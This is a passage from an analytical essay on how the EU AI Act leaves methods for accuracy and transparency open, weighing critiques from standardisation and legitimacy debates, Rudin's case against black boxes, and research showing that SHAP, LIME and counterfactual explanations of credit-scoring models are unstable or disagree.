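Industry groups have also used technology neutrality to argue against special rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. In November 2023, DOT Europe, BSA, CCIA and other associations of technology companies argued that the Act should regulate AI according to the risk of its use, whatever the type of technology. The governments of France, Germany and Italy took a similar position, saying that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

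Language models exposed a weakness in that design. The 2021 proposal classified a system by its intended purpose, but the same model can draft a letter, grade an essay or assess a loan application. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes how lawmakers responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules include a technical figure, which the New Approach normally avoids. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

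Ojanen concludes that these departures from neutrality made the Act more future-proof, because without them it would have been badly outdated. That seems right, but it is about which technologies the Act covers, while the argument against naming SHAP is about how a provider meets a duty. Open wording kept Article 13 usable for language models, but it could not correct the assumption that every system has one purpose.

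DIGITALEUROPE warned in 2021 that applying the product-safety model to AI would be challenging for most companies, particularly smaller software providers, and expected high compliance costs and a lot of paperwork. Many software firms have never had to work with CE marking, which toy makers have used for decades. A small scoring firm might prefer to be told which method to use, because it would not have to pay experts to choose one and defend the choice.

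### Where the approach has worked

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that results-based rules have proved workable in many traditional product sectors. For example, the 1988 toy directive, as the European Commission summarised it, required parts of toys for children under 36 months to be too big to swallow easily. The directive didn't tell manufacturers what material to use or how to attach a teddy bear's eyes.

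The requirement was precise enough to assess without a standard. An inspector could pull an eye off a toy and see whether a small child might swallow it. The European toy standard later made the check more consistent with a small cylinder, and a toy fails if a loose part fits inside it.

The AI Act's requirements vary more in how easily an authority can check them. An authority can check whether the scoring firm set its pass marks before testing, because the file is dated. It can also see that a model that approves everybody is inaccurate. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying what share of defaulters a model has to catch.

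EU law contained vague essential requirements before the AI Act. Schepel points to the 2001 directive on general product safety, which made it an essential requirement to sell only products with minimal risks that are "considered as acceptable". In Schepel's view, the original condition that requirements be precise had become "a rather unfunny joke". But an authority assessing an ordinary consumer product can often draw on long experience of how such products injure people, and it has much less experience of judging AI systems.

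Results-based rules also need standards that are ready in time. Timing was a concern from the start, and in 1989 the European Commission wrote that the standards bodies would have to work faster to support the new directives. For toys and machinery, national standards could serve as a temporary substitute because countries had been regulating those products for years. AI providers have no comparable set of national standards to use in the meantime. The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that late standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected.

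The third condition is broad agreement on what counts as safe, which took time to reach even in product safety. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards for Safety*, written about sixteen years after the New Approach began, reports that safety standards were contentious at first but later caused few problems. It attributes this partly to the technical forum where the parties worked towards consensus and partly to the EU's laws on product safety and liability.

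Nobody in that forum had to oppose protecting children from choking. A larger, more firmly attached eye makes the toy safer and costs the manufacturer a little more. In credit scoring, a stricter cut-off protects the bank from defaults and some borrowers from debts they cannot repay, but the bank also refuses more people who would have repaid. More consultation might produce a compromise between these groups, but it would not reveal a technically correct cut-off.

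Some high-risk AI systems are much closer to toys. If software in a lift is meant to stop the doors from closing on a passenger, everyone agrees on what counts as failure, and an engineer can test the software with a dummy. Lift makers and inspectors also have long experience with the mechanical version. There is a strong case for leaving methods open for such systems, and standards writers can probably agree on how reliable the software should be.

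The Council did not consider the New Approach suitable for everything. It wanted each law to cover products similar enough to share essential requirements, and it wrote that the approach "would have little sense" where authorities could protect the public only by including many manufacturing specifications. The AI Act applies one set of requirements to AI for lift doors, tumour detection, essay grading and loans. A shared duty to test for accuracy makes sense for all of these uses, but the accuracy people can reasonably expect has to be settled separately for each.

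## Three objections to leaving methods open

The AI Act leaves much of the decision about how accurate and transparent a high-risk system must be to standards bodies and providers. Critics make three objections. The first is that the duties are too vague for companies to comply with or for authorities to check. The second is that the choices are political, so private bodies should not make them. The third is that the Act pursues the wrong goal, because an explanation added to a complex model gives people false comfort. Many of these critics were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act kept most of the open wording they objected to.

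### Vague duties and legal certainty

An engineer at the scoring firm who has to make the model "sufficiently transparent" must decide whether the bank's screen should show three reasons for a score or ten, whether it should show how uncertain the score is, and how often the stated reasons may be wrong. Article 13 does not settle any of this. Auditors also lack a figure to compare the system with, so one competent auditor could pass it and another could fail it, and nobody could show which was mistaken. A company should be able to find out in advance what the law requires, particularly when a breach can lead to a heavy fine.

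*Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) traces part of the problem to computer scientists and lawyers using the word "transparency" differently. In computer science, a model is transparent if a person can see how it turns inputs into outputs. In law, transparency concerns the system's dealings with its users, its developers and wider society, and it serves other ends, such as letting people contest a decision. A bank's scorecard is transparent in the computer scientist's sense, but a lawyer would not call its use transparent if the bank never told applicants about it.

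The purposes differ too. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, lawyers have mostly wanted transparency for accountability, so that people can assign blame when an output is wrong. This differs from trustworthiness, which gives users good reason to accept an output. A firm that designs for trust might show loan officers a short list of plausible reasons, but a court deciding who caused a wrongful refusal would want to know which version of the model ran, on what data, and what the officer saw.

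Gyevnar and colleagues concluded that the 2021 proposal gave developers too little detail to make design decisions. The proposal called for an appropriate degree of transparency without distinguishing between applications. They also doubted that anyone could "fully understand" a complex model's capacities and limitations, as the proposal required of human overseers. The final Act instead requires overseers to understand these properly, a standard that is easier to meet but no easier to measure.

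It is also unclear whether replacing the explanation tool counts as a substantial modification. Suppose the firm's model still predicts well, but researchers have found a better way to explain its scores. If switching tools counts, the firm has to repeat the conformity assessment, and Gyevnar and colleagues warn that this could deter companies from upgrading. An unplanned replacement could well count under the final definition, because it may affect compliance with Article 13.

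Defenders of the Act can reply with an argument from the same paper. Gyevnar and colleagues think computer scientists are wrong to read legal duties as engineering instructions. In their view, it is better to ask which design decisions help or hinder the law's aims, and to expect courts to make the wording more specific case by case. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment has already done this for the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved".

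But that judgment came almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply, and only because a customer went to court. The reply works for the law in the long run but is less useful to a firm that must sign a declaration of conformity before its first sale. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who interprets the requirements alone bears the risk of misreading them.

### Two attempts to supply the detail

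Researchers have begun to fill the gap themselves. One proposal, from June 2026, is the explanation card, a note on when an explanation holds.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* illustrates the need with a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34, she is assuming that being two years older makes no difference and that a balance above the target is at least as good as the target. With a complex model, either assumption can be false, and she can't tell from the bank's suggestion whether they hold.

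The card for a refused loan contains:

- the decision, and the change that would have reversed it;
- the conditions under which that change works, including whether the applicant can safely exceed the target;
- a warning about other changes, such as a new job, that could lead to another refusal;
- a description of similar applicants who would get the same decision and the same advice.

The paper also states the conditions mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for an applicant with data *x*, and let *t* be the cut-off. The suggested change produces new data *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*. The suggestion is stable if there are lower and upper limits around each value in *x*′ such that every combination of values within them also scores at least *t*. It is stable in a second way if everyone whose data falls within certain limits around *x* is refused, and the same change would get each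 of them approved. The paper proves that a suggestion is informative about how the model behaves exactly when it has at least one of these kinds of stability.

They designed another card for SHAP, the method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 43-year-old patient, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. Values near zero for patients in their fifties might lead a doctor to think this patient's predicted risk would rise with age. The card plots the values for the 50 most similar patients and adds two lines that mark how far the prediction moves when only age changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor cannot draw that conclusion from the plot.

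The cards make the provider responsible for working out what an explanation means, which seems right because an applicant cannot examine the model. But they do not set a standard for how good an explanation has to be. A bank could truthfully write on a card that its advice holds only for savings between $14,000 and $14,001. The applicant would then know that the advice was nearly useless, but an authority would still have to decide whether the bank had complied. A provider also needs a different card for each explanation method and use, and the researchers have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings.

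The other attempt, published in November 2026, is the checklist that Punzi and colleagues drew up for recruitment software built on another company's language model. It has 94 items and 488 questions. Developers answer with evidence, which compliance staff then use to judge whether the system satisfies every item. These are some of the questions, in shortened form:

| Provision | Question for the provider |
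|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | Is the system interpretable by design or a black box? |
| Article 13(1) | How do you define a sufficient and appropriate degree of transparency, and how did you check that definition with recruiters? |
| Article 13(1) | Does the information you give about an output accurately reflect the process that generated it, and how do you verify this? |
| Article 13(1) | How do you tell recruiters that the difference between two candidates' scores is not statistically significant? |
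| Article 14(4)(c) | Which tools help the people overseeing the system to interpret its output? |
| Annex IV(3) | Below what level of confidence do you treat results as unreliable, and why? |

Another question is which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. Punzi and colleagues suggest using as evidence the language model's instructions and tests in which developers remove an item from a CV and see how the score changes.

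An auditor could work with such a list, because missing answers and answers without evidence are easy to spot. But the second question in the table leaves the provider to define words that the Act does not define. Two companies could define "sufficient" transparency very differently, each support its definition with a survey of recruiters, and both complete the checklist. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the list in user studies. A lender would also need to rewrite many of the questions, because they concern CVs and job descriptions.

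Both proposals therefore only partly answer the objection about legal certainty. They give engineers something to build and auditors something to inspect, but the provider still decides how much is enough.

### Who may decide what people must accept

If CEN and CENELEC removed that uncertainty by writing a figure into a standard, other critics would object more strongly, because they think a private body should not choose the figure.

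Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* goes through the 2021 proposal article by article to show how many seemingly technical details involve value choices. Examples include whether the screen should show a red warning when a system is 80% confident in its output, which of two equally plausible explanations the user should see, and whether laboratory testing is enough or the provider must run a trial in real conditions. Article 10 requires providers to formulate assumptions about what their data measure. Veale calls this inherently political because it means deciding what makes a good essay or an uncreditworthy person.

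In the loan example, setting the warning at 80% confidence rather than 60% would send more applications to a loan officer, which would cost the bank money but give some applicants a second chance. An engineer can estimate both effects, but the choice of threshold depends on how much weight the bank's costs should have against an applicant's chance of a loan.

Veale argues that standards bodies cannot avoid the problem by staying general. If they leave the threshold to providers, they are not really setting a standard, yet a provider who follows the document still gets the presumption of conformity. A single standard would also have to cover software that helps judges, monitors a telecoms network or tries to detect lies. Making it specific enough to be useful for any of these would require more political choices.

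In a 2025 thesis, Gornet finds that standards bodies avoid hard normative choices by writing high-level standards that repeat the content of ethics charters and are too imprecise to work as compliance measures. If so, the objections about certainty and legitimacy compound each other, because the bodies that could supply the detail have a good reason not to.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, call standardisation "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". They describe CEN and CENELEC as arguably the most important actors in the proposal, although it did not name either body. Consumer organisations lack the resources to take part in such specialised work, and most communities affected by AI systems have no experience of it. The elected European Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards.

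This also raises a constitutional problem. In its Meroni judgments of 1958, the Court of Justice restricted the power of European institutions to delegate discretionary decisions to outside bodies. Harmonised standards have escaped that restriction so far because they count as voluntary documents from private organisations. But courts have started to examine private standards bodies more closely, as the Court did in the Fra.bo case. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that people have little protection against bad standards if courts cannot review them, but that the arrangement starts to look like unlawful delegation if courts review them as rules. They write that bringing fundamental rights into such a system could plant a "constitutional bomb" under it.

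Later writers have mostly developed these points. De Vries, Kanevskaia and De Jager (2023) discuss the "privatization" of AI regulation and what it means for democratic legitimacy. Ebers, in *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*, adds that interest groups are too little involved and that standards are hard to challenge in court. *Standardised bias?* similarly observes that Article 10 sets out principles on bias but leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, from the digital rights network EDRi, draws the clearest line, accepting standards for uniform technical compliance but saying the Act should not delegate any decision that may affect key political and legal points.

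Defenders answer that the elected institutions have already made the main political choices. Parliament and the Council decided that credit scoring is high-risk, that providers must look for discriminatory bias, and that a person must be able to override the output. Standards are voluntary, and the Commission decides whether to give them legal effect. CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, notes that the Commission's draft request required CEN and CENELEC to involve human rights experts and civil society, though some critics thought this far from sufficient. If a standard neglects fundamental rights, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

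The claim that standards are optional is the weakest part of this defence. Schepel's account of Fra.bo suggests that a firm may be legally free to ignore a standard and still lose its customers by doing so. The Commission's powers are a better answer, because they put a public body in charge of the final step. Their value depends on whether the Commission has the staff and the will to reject a standard that is technically sound but favours providers.

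Defenders can also argue that Parliament is poorly placed to set numerical thresholds for AI. It could vote on a speed limit, since 50 kilometres per hour means the same on every street, but it could not sensibly require every credit model to catch 62% of defaulters, because that share depends on the cut-off, the borrowers and the definition of default. Gyevnar and colleagues point to the approach the United Kingdom was then planning, in which each sector's regulator would apply general principles to AI. A financial regulator understands lending and may have a legal duty to consider human rights. Leaving the decision to such regulators would answer much of the objection about legitimacy without putting numbers in the Act, although the same model could then face different expectations in different sectors.

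### Explanation as the wrong target

Other critics think that explaining a complex model after it has been trained is a poor goal, so even precise, democratically chosen rules on explanation would not satisfy them.

Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that many post-hoc explanations are simpler models that imitate the original. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, the bank could use the imitation instead, which people can understand. So whenever there is still a reason to keep the complex model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten, and the applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

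Even an explanation that predicts the output correctly can give the wrong reason for it. Rudin uses the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. In lending, an explanation might name the applicant's postcode when the model in fact used her income. If the bank had recorded her income wrongly, she might complain of discrimination by neighbourhood and never notice the error.

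Rudin disputes the usual defence of complex models, that they are more accurate. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data that consist of meaningful, well-organised items, as most loan applications do. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models' results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

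On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which relies on more than 130 factors. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

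Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, and suggests that the ban could cover credit scoring. A weaker version would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Annex IV of the AI Act similarly requires providers to record their technical trade-offs. But a firm that never tried an interpretable model has no such trade-off to record, whereas the weaker rule would force it to try one.

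The argument is less convincing against counterfactual explanations. If the bank tells an applicant that she would have passed with repayments below 35% of her income, it can check this by rerunning the model with different figures. Once confirmed, the statement is exactly true of the model, however complex the model is. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would alter the outcome may differ from person to person, and that such explanations do not help a decision-maker combine the score with information outside the database. These are real limits, but they show only that the explanation is incomplete, not that it is false.

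A second group of critics, writing mainly about medicine, would put testing before explanation, because they consider a convincing explanation weak evidence that something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain, because experience showed that it worked. For a long time, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from breast cancer patients because of a plausible theory about recurrence that clinical trials later disproved. These critics think regulators should demand trials for each intended use, comparison with existing practice, and monitoring afterwards.

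*To explain or not to explain?* summarises the case similarly, saying that a system's performance matters more than its ability to explain itself, provided somebody has validated its outputs. It also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), quoted in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, object that an explanation method "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean". A heat map may show that the edge of a lung influenced a model's output, but the doctor has to guess whether the model detected a tumour there or a mark left by the scanner. More recently, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that many explanation techniques risk adding uncertainty about how to interpret a result.

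The two remedies conflict when the more accurate model is harder to interpret. If a simple model and a complex one are equally accurate, supporters of testing lose nothing by choosing the simple one. But suppose an interpretable program finds 90 of every 100 tumours and a black box finds 95, with the same number of false alarms. Someone who insists on interpretability accepts five more missed tumours per 100. Some writers have called that preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may reasonably prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. Rudin's main rule would not forbid the black box in the tumour example, since it applies only when performance is equal, but a law requiring interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions would forbid it.

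A well-known hospital example shows why neither side gives way. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die. The ranking was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could safely go home, some patients with asthma might have died. Supporters of interpretable models say doctors could have seen the odd rule in a readable model and corrected it. Supporters of testing say the network correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, and should not be used for a different purpose without a trial. Both are correct, but reading a model can reveal such a problem before any patient is at risk, and it also catches problems nobody thought to test for.

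Testing alone would not be enough for credit decisions. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, but a rejected loan applicant may also want to check whether the bank used the wrong data about her, and she cannot learn that from a trial on 10,000 other borrowers. European law gives her a right to an explanation for that reason, so a lender could not replace explanations with test results, however good.

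Defenders of the Act reply that it does not force a choice between these remedies. It requires testing for every high-risk system, and it lets the scoring firm sell a scorecard and a hospital supplier sell a neural network. Defenders can also point out that a duty to use interpretable models would bring back the vagueness the first group of critics complain about. Rudin accepts that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, because it means different things in different fields. Lawmakers would also have to define "equally well". If the firm's neural network catches 310 of 500 defaulters and its scorecard catches 300, one expert might call that a tie and another a two-point loss.

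The political choice doesn't disappear either. One of Rudin's methods for building a simple model looks for the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ = 0.01, the model gains another rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Somebody has to set λ, and so decide how many extra mistakes a more readable model is worth.

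A universal ban on black boxes would indeed be hard to define and could lead to deaths in medicine. But this defence is much less persuasive for credit scoring, where the data suit simple models and applicants are entitled to reasons. Rudin's weaker rule would work for credit scoring without naming any technique. The bank would have to show how well an interpretable model could perform, and an authority could then ask why customers should accept a more opaque one.

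The Act's critics and defenders disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether current methods can explain a complex model's output faithfully enough for a bank and an applicant to rely on the explanation. The second is whether experts can set an "appropriate" level of accuracy by technical means, or whether every figure depends on whose losses they count. The third is whether the standards bodies are producing rules that are precise enough to follow and have been approved by someone the public can hold to account.

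## Whether current explanation methods can deliver what the law asks

Under EU law, a bank that refuses a loan because of a score should tell the applicant what the model did with her data, and the loan officer should interpret the score correctly. Both can read the reasons for a scorecard's result from a table of points, but a neural network or a large collection of decision trees requires a post-hoc method to produce reasons, and their quality depends on that method.

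### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Suppose a complex model rejects an applicant who missed two payments in the past year and spends 46% of her income repaying debt.

LIME begins with thousands of altered copies of her data, some with a higher income, others with one fewer missed payment. The engineer runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to her real data, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula might show that, for people like her, each extra percentage point of debt raises the chance of refusal by one point. The engineer has to choose the number of copies and how quickly the weight falls as they become less like her data. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that both choices change the explanation.

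SHAP divides the gap between her result and the average result among the inputs.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, but there are usually many such changes. With a typical complex model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in German Credit, a widely used data set of 1,000 loan applicants. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how the engineer compares, say, €200 more income with one fewer missed payment.

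A rule-based surrogate imitates the complex model with "if … then" rules, either for all applicants or only for those similar to one applicant. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes LORE, which produces one rule for the decision and others showing what would change it. For this applicant, the first rule might be "if missed payments are at least 2 and repayments exceed 40% of income, refuse". Another method, Anchors, reports a rule and its precision, the share of people fitting the rule who get the same result. At 95% precision, the model gives one in twenty of those people a different result.

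### How the reference population changes the main reason

SHAP applies a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The share of input *j* is

*φ*(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *d* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every selection *S* of the other inputs. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest come from people in a reference population. In effect, the formula reveals her data one input at a time, records how much the output moves when input *j* appears, and averages over every possible order.

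Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. In the first column of figures below, the chance of refusal is 0.10 when neither input is known. Revealing the missed payments first raises it by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. Revealing them second raises it by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60. Their share is the average of the two increases, 0.30. The same calculation for high debt gives increases of 0.10 and 0.30, so its share is 0.20. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

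| | First reference population | Second reference population |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal, neither input known | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Only missed payments known | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Only high debt known | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Both known | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SHAP value of missed payments | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SHAP value of high debt | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With the second population, high debt becomes the main reason, although the applicant, the model and the refusal are the same. Both columns could come from a model that gives a 5% chance of refusal to people with neither missed payments nor high debt, 20% to those with only missed payments, 15% to those with only high debt and 60% to those with both. In the first population, one person in nine has missed payments and one in four has high debt. In the second, which might be the customers of a lender that specialises in poor credit records, two-thirds have missed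 payments and one in eight has high debt. Missed payments hardly distinguish the applicant from that group, so SHAP attributes little of the refusal to them.

Bordt and colleagues showed the effect with artificial data on two groups of people. When they switched the reference from one group to everybody, almost all the attribution moved from one input to the other.

The AI Act does not say which reference population to use. The GDPR case law, which requires a description of the procedure "actually applied", doesn't settle this either, because the bank applied the same model in both columns. A bank that writes "your main problem was debt" should therefore name the comparison group. Otherwise it could choose whichever group produces the least awkward reason.

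### An attempt to score the methods against the Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank the methods by how well they suit each explanation duty. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They went through 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods, kept the ten that at least ten surveys cited, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties:

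| Method and what it produces | Brief | Detailed | Stable | Resists manipulation | Names only inputs that mattered | Misses none that mattered | Covers the full rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DiCE: several different counterfactuals | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Anchors | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| CEM: smallest set of facts that supports or would change the result | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
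| Decision tree imitating the model | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| RuleFit: rules from many trees plus a linear formula | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| RuleSHAP: RuleFit guided by SHAP | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| PDP: average effect of an input, as a curve | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ICE: the same curve for each person | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The first two properties measure complexity, the next two robustness and the last three faithfulness. A legal expert on the team then decided which properties each article demands. A mandatory property has a weight *λ* of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Within each of the three categories, a method's score is

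Σ (*λ* × rating) / Σ *λ*,

with the ratings converted to fractions of 5. The score for an article is the average over the categories it requires. A method scores zero if it explains the wrong thing or works at the wrong stage. Article 86 needs an explanation of one decision after the bank has taken it, which rules out PDP. The technical file needs an account of the whole model before sale, which rules out LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE.

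For Article 86, the researchers treated brevity, stability and the first two faithfulness properties as mandatory, and resistance to manipulation as partly required. SHAP therefore scores 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for brevity, which averages to 0.80.

| Provision | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86, applicant | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
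| Articles 13 and 14, deployer and overseer | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, authority | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

By the same formula, CEM and DiCE tie with RuleSHAP for third place under Article 86.

Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores do not prove compliance. The scores are relative to the ten methods compared, and the Act sets no pass mark, so nobody can say whether 0.80 is enough. The ratings began as ChatGPT estimates, and the researchers changed every one after checking them against the literature.

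The researchers also raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking did not change. They did not vary the ratings, which matter more. If SHAP's stability rating were 1, the same as Anchors', instead of 4, its score for Article 86 would fall from 0.80 to 0.67, just below that of Anchors. The rating of 4 assumes a fixed model and input. SHAP's high ratings for faithfulness assume that engineers calculate SHAP values exactly, but in practice they usually estimate them.

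### Whether the same method gives the same answer twice

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, each time with a different sample of 100 people as the reference. On Give Me Some Credit, a data set of 45,000 borrowers, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs when the model was a neural network. On German Credit, the leading input kept first place in about 96% of runs. Even there, the three main reasons for refusing one applicant were completely different in two runs, although the model was very confident in the refusal. One run listed the loan amount, existing credit lines and duration, and the other listed savings, checking account and credit history.

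A better way of sampling the reference population reduced the 42.9% only to 32.0%. Summarising the population as a few typical borrowers made the runs much more consistent, but the top three reasons then usually differed from those calculated with the full population. Fixing the random sample in the software would also give the bank the same answer every time, but that answer would be no more accurate.

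The firm could instead use the whole population. Ten inputs give 1,024 selections, so a reference population of 36,000 borrowers requires about 37 million calculations per applicant without shortcuts. That is a lot to run for every applicant, though perhaps not for the few who ask for an explanation.

Rankings of which inputs matter most are steadier across all customers than for individual applicants. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports on 100 models of credit-card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four. Agreement between the full rankings was 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical, although inputs in the middle changed position. These rankings add up SHAP values over all customers, so the errors in individual cases partly cancel out. A bank can therefore be more confident about which inputs matter most to its model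 overall than about which mattered most for one applicant.

Small presentation choices can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) left the model unchanged but grouped exact ages into bands for the explanation. Depending on the setting, SHAP values changed considerably for 45% to 94% of people, although the predicted result did not change. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next, which supports Sovrano and colleagues' low rating of LIME.

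### Disagreement about which reason is right

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They then compared six methods on four data sets and found that the methods often disagreed, more so on the German Credit data set than on a criminal justice data set with fewer inputs. When they showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

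*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a less alarming interpretation. Many methods calculate different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. LIME estimates how the result changes for inputs close to the applicant's, while SHAP compares her with a population. Before drawing conclusions from a conflict, an engineer should check that both methods explain the same output, group the inputs in the same way and treat missing inputs alike. Such differences probably account for much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues observed. But these checks don't help a bank that has to give "the main elements of the decision", because the law doesn't specify which quantity makes an element a main one. The bank can't simply use the best method either, because *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a controlled comparison, found that no method was best in every setting.

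The explanation also depends on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions on 24 data sets. In 35.4% of the pairs, SHAP ranked the inputs substantially differently for the two models. The rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. For a defendant rated high-risk by two models, one explanation put previous convictions first and the other put age first.

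Two models can reach the same result by different routes, and faithful explanations of them should then differ, so such differences are not evidence that SHAP is unfaithful. But they do mean that the reasons given to an applicant depend partly on which type of model the firm bought or built. Providers can also manipulate models and explanation methods so that the stated reasons look harmless.

An auditor might hope to settle these disputes by measuring faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of the measures are easy to illustrate. Sufficiency asks how much of the result remains if the model receives only the stated reason, and comprehensiveness asks how much disappears without it. Suppose an applicant has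 missed payments, high debt and a short employment history, and her chance of refusal is 0.60:

| Stated reason | Chance of refusal with this reason alone | Chance of refusal without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| High debt | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Missed payments are the better explanation by sufficiency, because they preserve more of the result on their own. Removing high debt lowers the chance of refusal by 0.25, compared with 0.10 for missed payments, so high debt is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. Debt has this effect because the model assigns especially high risk to debt combined with a short employment history.

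Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should guide the choice of measure. They tested this on the notices that American lenders must send after refusing credit, which list the "principal reasons". The form and purpose of the notice justified some parts of one bank's procedure for selecting reasons but did not settle whether others were justified. European applicants need explanations both to learn what to change to get a different result next time, which favours comprehensiveness, and to check for errors, which requires seeing every input that played a part.

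*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for caution with complex models. It starts with all the models a bank might be using. The applicant's result rules out some of them, and the explanation rules out more. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of people. If the model could be a decision tree of any size, neither SHAP nor Anchors is informative, but both become informative if the tree's depth is limited. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how sharply the model's output can change.

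Correctly calculated SHAP values might therefore give the applicant no information about how the model would treat her with slightly different data next year. The provider can supply that information by checking how the model behaves on data close to hers and reporting the result, as in the explanation cards. Printing more SHAP values would not help the bank supply it, because Günther and colleagues show that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations.

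### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Article 14 is partly about noticing when the output is wrong, and even a faithful explanation could fail to help the loan officer do that. Several recent experiments have measured whether explanations help people notice such errors.

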